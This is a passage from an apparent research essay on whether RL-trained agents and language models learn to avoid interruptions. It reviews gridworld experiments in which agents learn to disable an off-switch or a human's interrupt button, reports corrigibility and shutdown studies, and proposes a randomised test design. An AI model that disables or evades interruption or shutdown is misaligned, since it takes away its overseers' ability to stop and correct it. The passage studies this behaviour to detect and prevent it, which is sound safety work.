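Language-model training doesn't meet this condition when a system discards interrupted answers, because long answers are more likely to be interrupted and length is part of the outcome. The trainer also can't simply remove the interrupted step, since the only reward comes at the end and covers the whole answer.

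### The off-switch experiment

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested whether agents would learn to disable an interruption. The agent moves around a small grid and loses 1 point per step. Reaching the goal earns 50 points and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts 100 steps. The only path to the goal crosses a cell that stops the agent half the time. A stopped agent stays in that cell until the episode ends, still losing 1 point per step. The agent can disable the stop by first taking a detour to step on a button.

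If the direct path took 10 steps and the detour added 4, an agent that ignored the button would score 40 half the time and −100 the other half, for an average of −30, while an agent that pressed the button would always score 36. The designers wanted the agent to ignore the button anyway, so their separate safety score counts only the episodes in which no stop occurs.

Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent for a million steps each, with 20 random seeds, and left out the worst quarter of the runs. A2C, which learns from the actions of its current policy, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, a neural-network descendant of Q-learning, did not. They note that the difference is only 4 points in their plots. This is probably the amount the detour subtracts from the safety score, since the reward at stake is much larger.

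Rainbow's result depended on learning from the move the agent was forced to make, rather than the one it chose. When the stop overrode the agent's choice to move left, the software forced it to move up, into a wall. If the record had contained "left" instead of "up", the agent would have learned that moving left from that cell leaves it stuck, which would make the button worth pressing.

Leike and colleagues explained the difference by whether an algorithm is on-policy, like Sarsa and A2C, or off-policy, like Q-learning and Rainbow. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this explanation is incomplete. They ran four algorithms on the off-switch task:

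| Algorithm | What it learns from | Disables the stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best next action | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | A next action sampled from its own policy | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | The next action it really takes | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | The total reward of an episode | Yes |

Virtual Sarsa, which matches Orseau and Armstrong's modified version, is on-policy and still ignores the stop, although some of its runs were unstable. Whether an algorithm ignores the stop depends on whether the quantity it optimises includes the effects of the interruption. Ignoring interruptions also has a drawback. In a second task, the agent could drink whisky that made its later moves unreliable. Agents trained with the two algorithms that ignored the stop drank it, because those algorithms assume that every later move will be carried out correctly.

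The language-model methods in use today are closer to the evolution strategies in this respect. GRPO computes an answer's advantage from the score it actually received, so a zero for a cut answer directly affects the update. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such policy-search methods can easily be made safe, while Leike and colleagues write that a simple change sometimes suffices. Importance ratios, which engineers call off-policy corrections, do not provide that change. They adjust how much a token counts when an older version of the policy wrote it, but they multiply a score that the cut has already lowered.

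### A forced stop and a resumed answer

The off-switch task meets all the conditions for learned avoidance. Being stopped greatly reduces the agent's reward, pressing the button prevents the stop, and random exploration is enough to find the button. The first condition does not hold for a paused text answer that the system fully restores, because the answer continues to the end and gets its normal score. The policy can still affect how often the system pauses it by writing more or less, but it gains nothing by doing so. Cutting off an answer and scoring it as zero is much closer to the off-switch task.

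Riedl and Harrison tested an intermediate case, in which the agent regains control after an interruption. A Q-learning agent earned 10 points for each step on a goal cell and lost 1 for each step elsewhere. A simulated person occasionally pressed a button that made the system move the agent away from the goal. The agent learned to walk to the button and disable it. Q-learning didn't prevent this, probably because the agent treated the moves as events in its environment rather than actions of its own.

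The researchers then hid the interruption from the agent. While the system moved the agent's body, the agent kept learning in a simulation where it was still at the goal. It returned to the real grid only after a copy of its policy had walked the body back. The agent never disabled the button, and it perceived a reward of 9,967 points per trial, the same as without interruptions.

If the agent instead regained control as soon as the person let go of the button, it had to walk back itself and its reward fell to 9,758. It still didn't learn to disable the button in 10,000 trials, even though disabling it could earn the agent 9,945. But when the researchers moved the button and removed the penalty for being away from the goal, the agent disabled it every time. An agent that isn't fully restored after an interruption can therefore learn to avoid interruptions, but losing reward doesn't guarantee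 that it will.

### What is known about language models

No published experiment seems to have trained language models with and without interruptions that reduce reward and measured whether they learn to avoid them. The nearest work tests parts of the question. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes using GRPO to train four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on tasks from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Comparing the models before and after training showed that reinforcement learning produced the gap between rewarded and intended behaviour. The two tasks with misleading rewards were a boat race and a task where the supervisor is sometimes absent. The off-switch task belongs to the same category but doesn't appear to have been used.

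Other work studies how agents respond to a shutdown they can anticipate. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts shutdown requests into recorded agent trajectories and checks whether the agent stops, postpones, refuses or asks for proof that the request is genuine. This measures how an agent behaves after training without identifying the cause. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) uses a gridworld based on the off-switch task. Agents that could disable the interruption did so 73.4% of the time, compared with 1.0% with a goal designed to accept updates. Its language-model experiment changes the goal in the prompt and involves no training.

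*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a possible remedy from Cullen and colleagues, which rewards agents for having no preference about episode length. In gridworlds, their agents learned to choose almost evenly between short and long episodes while doing well in each. Applying this to text would be harder, because the right length of an answer depends on the problem.

Equal benchmark scores also don't show whether a policy has learned to avoid interruptions. AReaL's models scored about as well as models trained synchronously, but accuracy can stay the same while behaviour changes. If long and short answers to a set of problems both succeed 80% of the time, a policy that cuts its share of long answers from 50% to 10% still scores 80%. Two effects can also cancel, such as a benefit from newer weights and a loss from overly brief reasoning. If a system fully restores paused answers,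 one would expect equal scores, so those scores aren't evidence about systems that cut answers off or drop them.

### A misleading comparison

Training logs might seem to offer an easy test, since they record which answers the system interrupted and how they scored. Suppose a system interrupts 60% of long answers and 10% of short ones. Long answers succeed 40% of the time and short ones 80%, and in neither group does an interruption make any difference. With 1,000 answers of each length, the log shows:

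| | Interrupted | Correct | Uninterrupted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 600 | 240 | 400 | 160 |
| Short | 100 | 80 | 900 | 720 |
| Total | 700 | 320 (46%) | 1,300 | 880 (68%) |

Interrupted answers do 22 percentage points worse because most of them are long, and long answers fail more often. Interruption itself does no harm, so the gap is an example of *confounding*.

Comparing answers of similar length would be enough in this example because it has only two lengths and no other differences. In real data, answers of the same length also come from problems of different difficulty. The interruption may also change the final length, if the new weights finish the answer differently.

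Assigning interruptions at random removes the link between interruption and everything that came before it. If the system interrupted a random half of the long answers and a random half of the short ones, the interrupted and uninterrupted groups would each have 500 long answers, 500 short answers and a success rate of 60%.

### A randomised test

The system can't predict which answers will be long, so it should decide at random whether to pause an answer when it reaches a fixed length. For example, it could pause each answer that reaches 4,000 tokens with a probability of one half. Paused and unpaused answers would then have the same mix of prefixes on average, and the difference in their mean rewards would estimate the average $\Delta(h)$ at that point. The comparison must include every answer that reached that length, even those the system later drops, because excluding them could reintroduce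 confounding.

With the weights frozen, the test could compare four treatments: no pause, a pause with the same weights, a pause with newer weights, and a cut scored as zero. The cut would check whether the test can detect a loss. At a success rate near 50%, each treatment would need about 9,800 independent answers for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference at the 5% significance level. Because a text prefix is easy to copy, the system could also continue the same prefix several times under each treatment, so that differences between prefixes don't affect the comparison. For an agent, the system would also have to copy the environment.

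Even if interruptions reduce reward, the policy might not learn to avoid them. Testing whether it does requires separate training runs from the same starting weights, with several random seeds per condition. The runs should vary whether an interruption carries a penalty, say 0.2 points, and whether the policy can affect the risk of interruption. In half of the runs, the system would pause 35% of answers after their first 100 tokens, before their lengths diverge, so the policy could not lower the risk by writing shorter answers. In the other half, the risk would rise with length, from 10% for short answers to 60% for long ones. The system would fully restore every paused answer, so that interruptions could reduce reward only through the penalty.

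Under the formula for $G$, interruptions favour short answers only in runs with both a penalty and a risk that rises with length. In those runs, short answers have an advantage of $0.2\times(0.6-0.1)=0.10$. If answers became shorter there than in the other three types of run, the policy would have learned to reduce its losses from interruption. Equally short answers in all four types would have another cause, such as a general length penalty.

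For each answer, the researchers would need to record:

- the prompt, the exact tokens, and the policy version and probability for each token;
- the probability and result of each random draw, and the time and position of each pause;
- what the system restored, including the cache, the remaining length allowance and, for agents, the environment and its clocks;
- the score before and after any penalty, the advantage, and whether the trainer used, masked or dropped the answer.

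Researchers should then measure behaviour on new problems, with interruptions switched off. The most important measures are answer length at a given difficulty and accuracy on problems that need long reasoning. They should also measure how early the policy states a result and how often it checks its work. For agents, they could count how often the policy calls tools, saves its progress, or tries to alter timers or the pausing software.

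Shorter answers alone wouldn't show whether the policy had learned anything about interruption. The researchers could add a notice that pauses are possible to half of the training prompts and apply the penalties only to those prompts. After training, they could compare answers with and without the notice, interrupting none of them. A policy that had only become brief would write equally short answers in both cases. If the answers were shorter only with the notice, the policy would have learned to respond to the prospect of an interruption.
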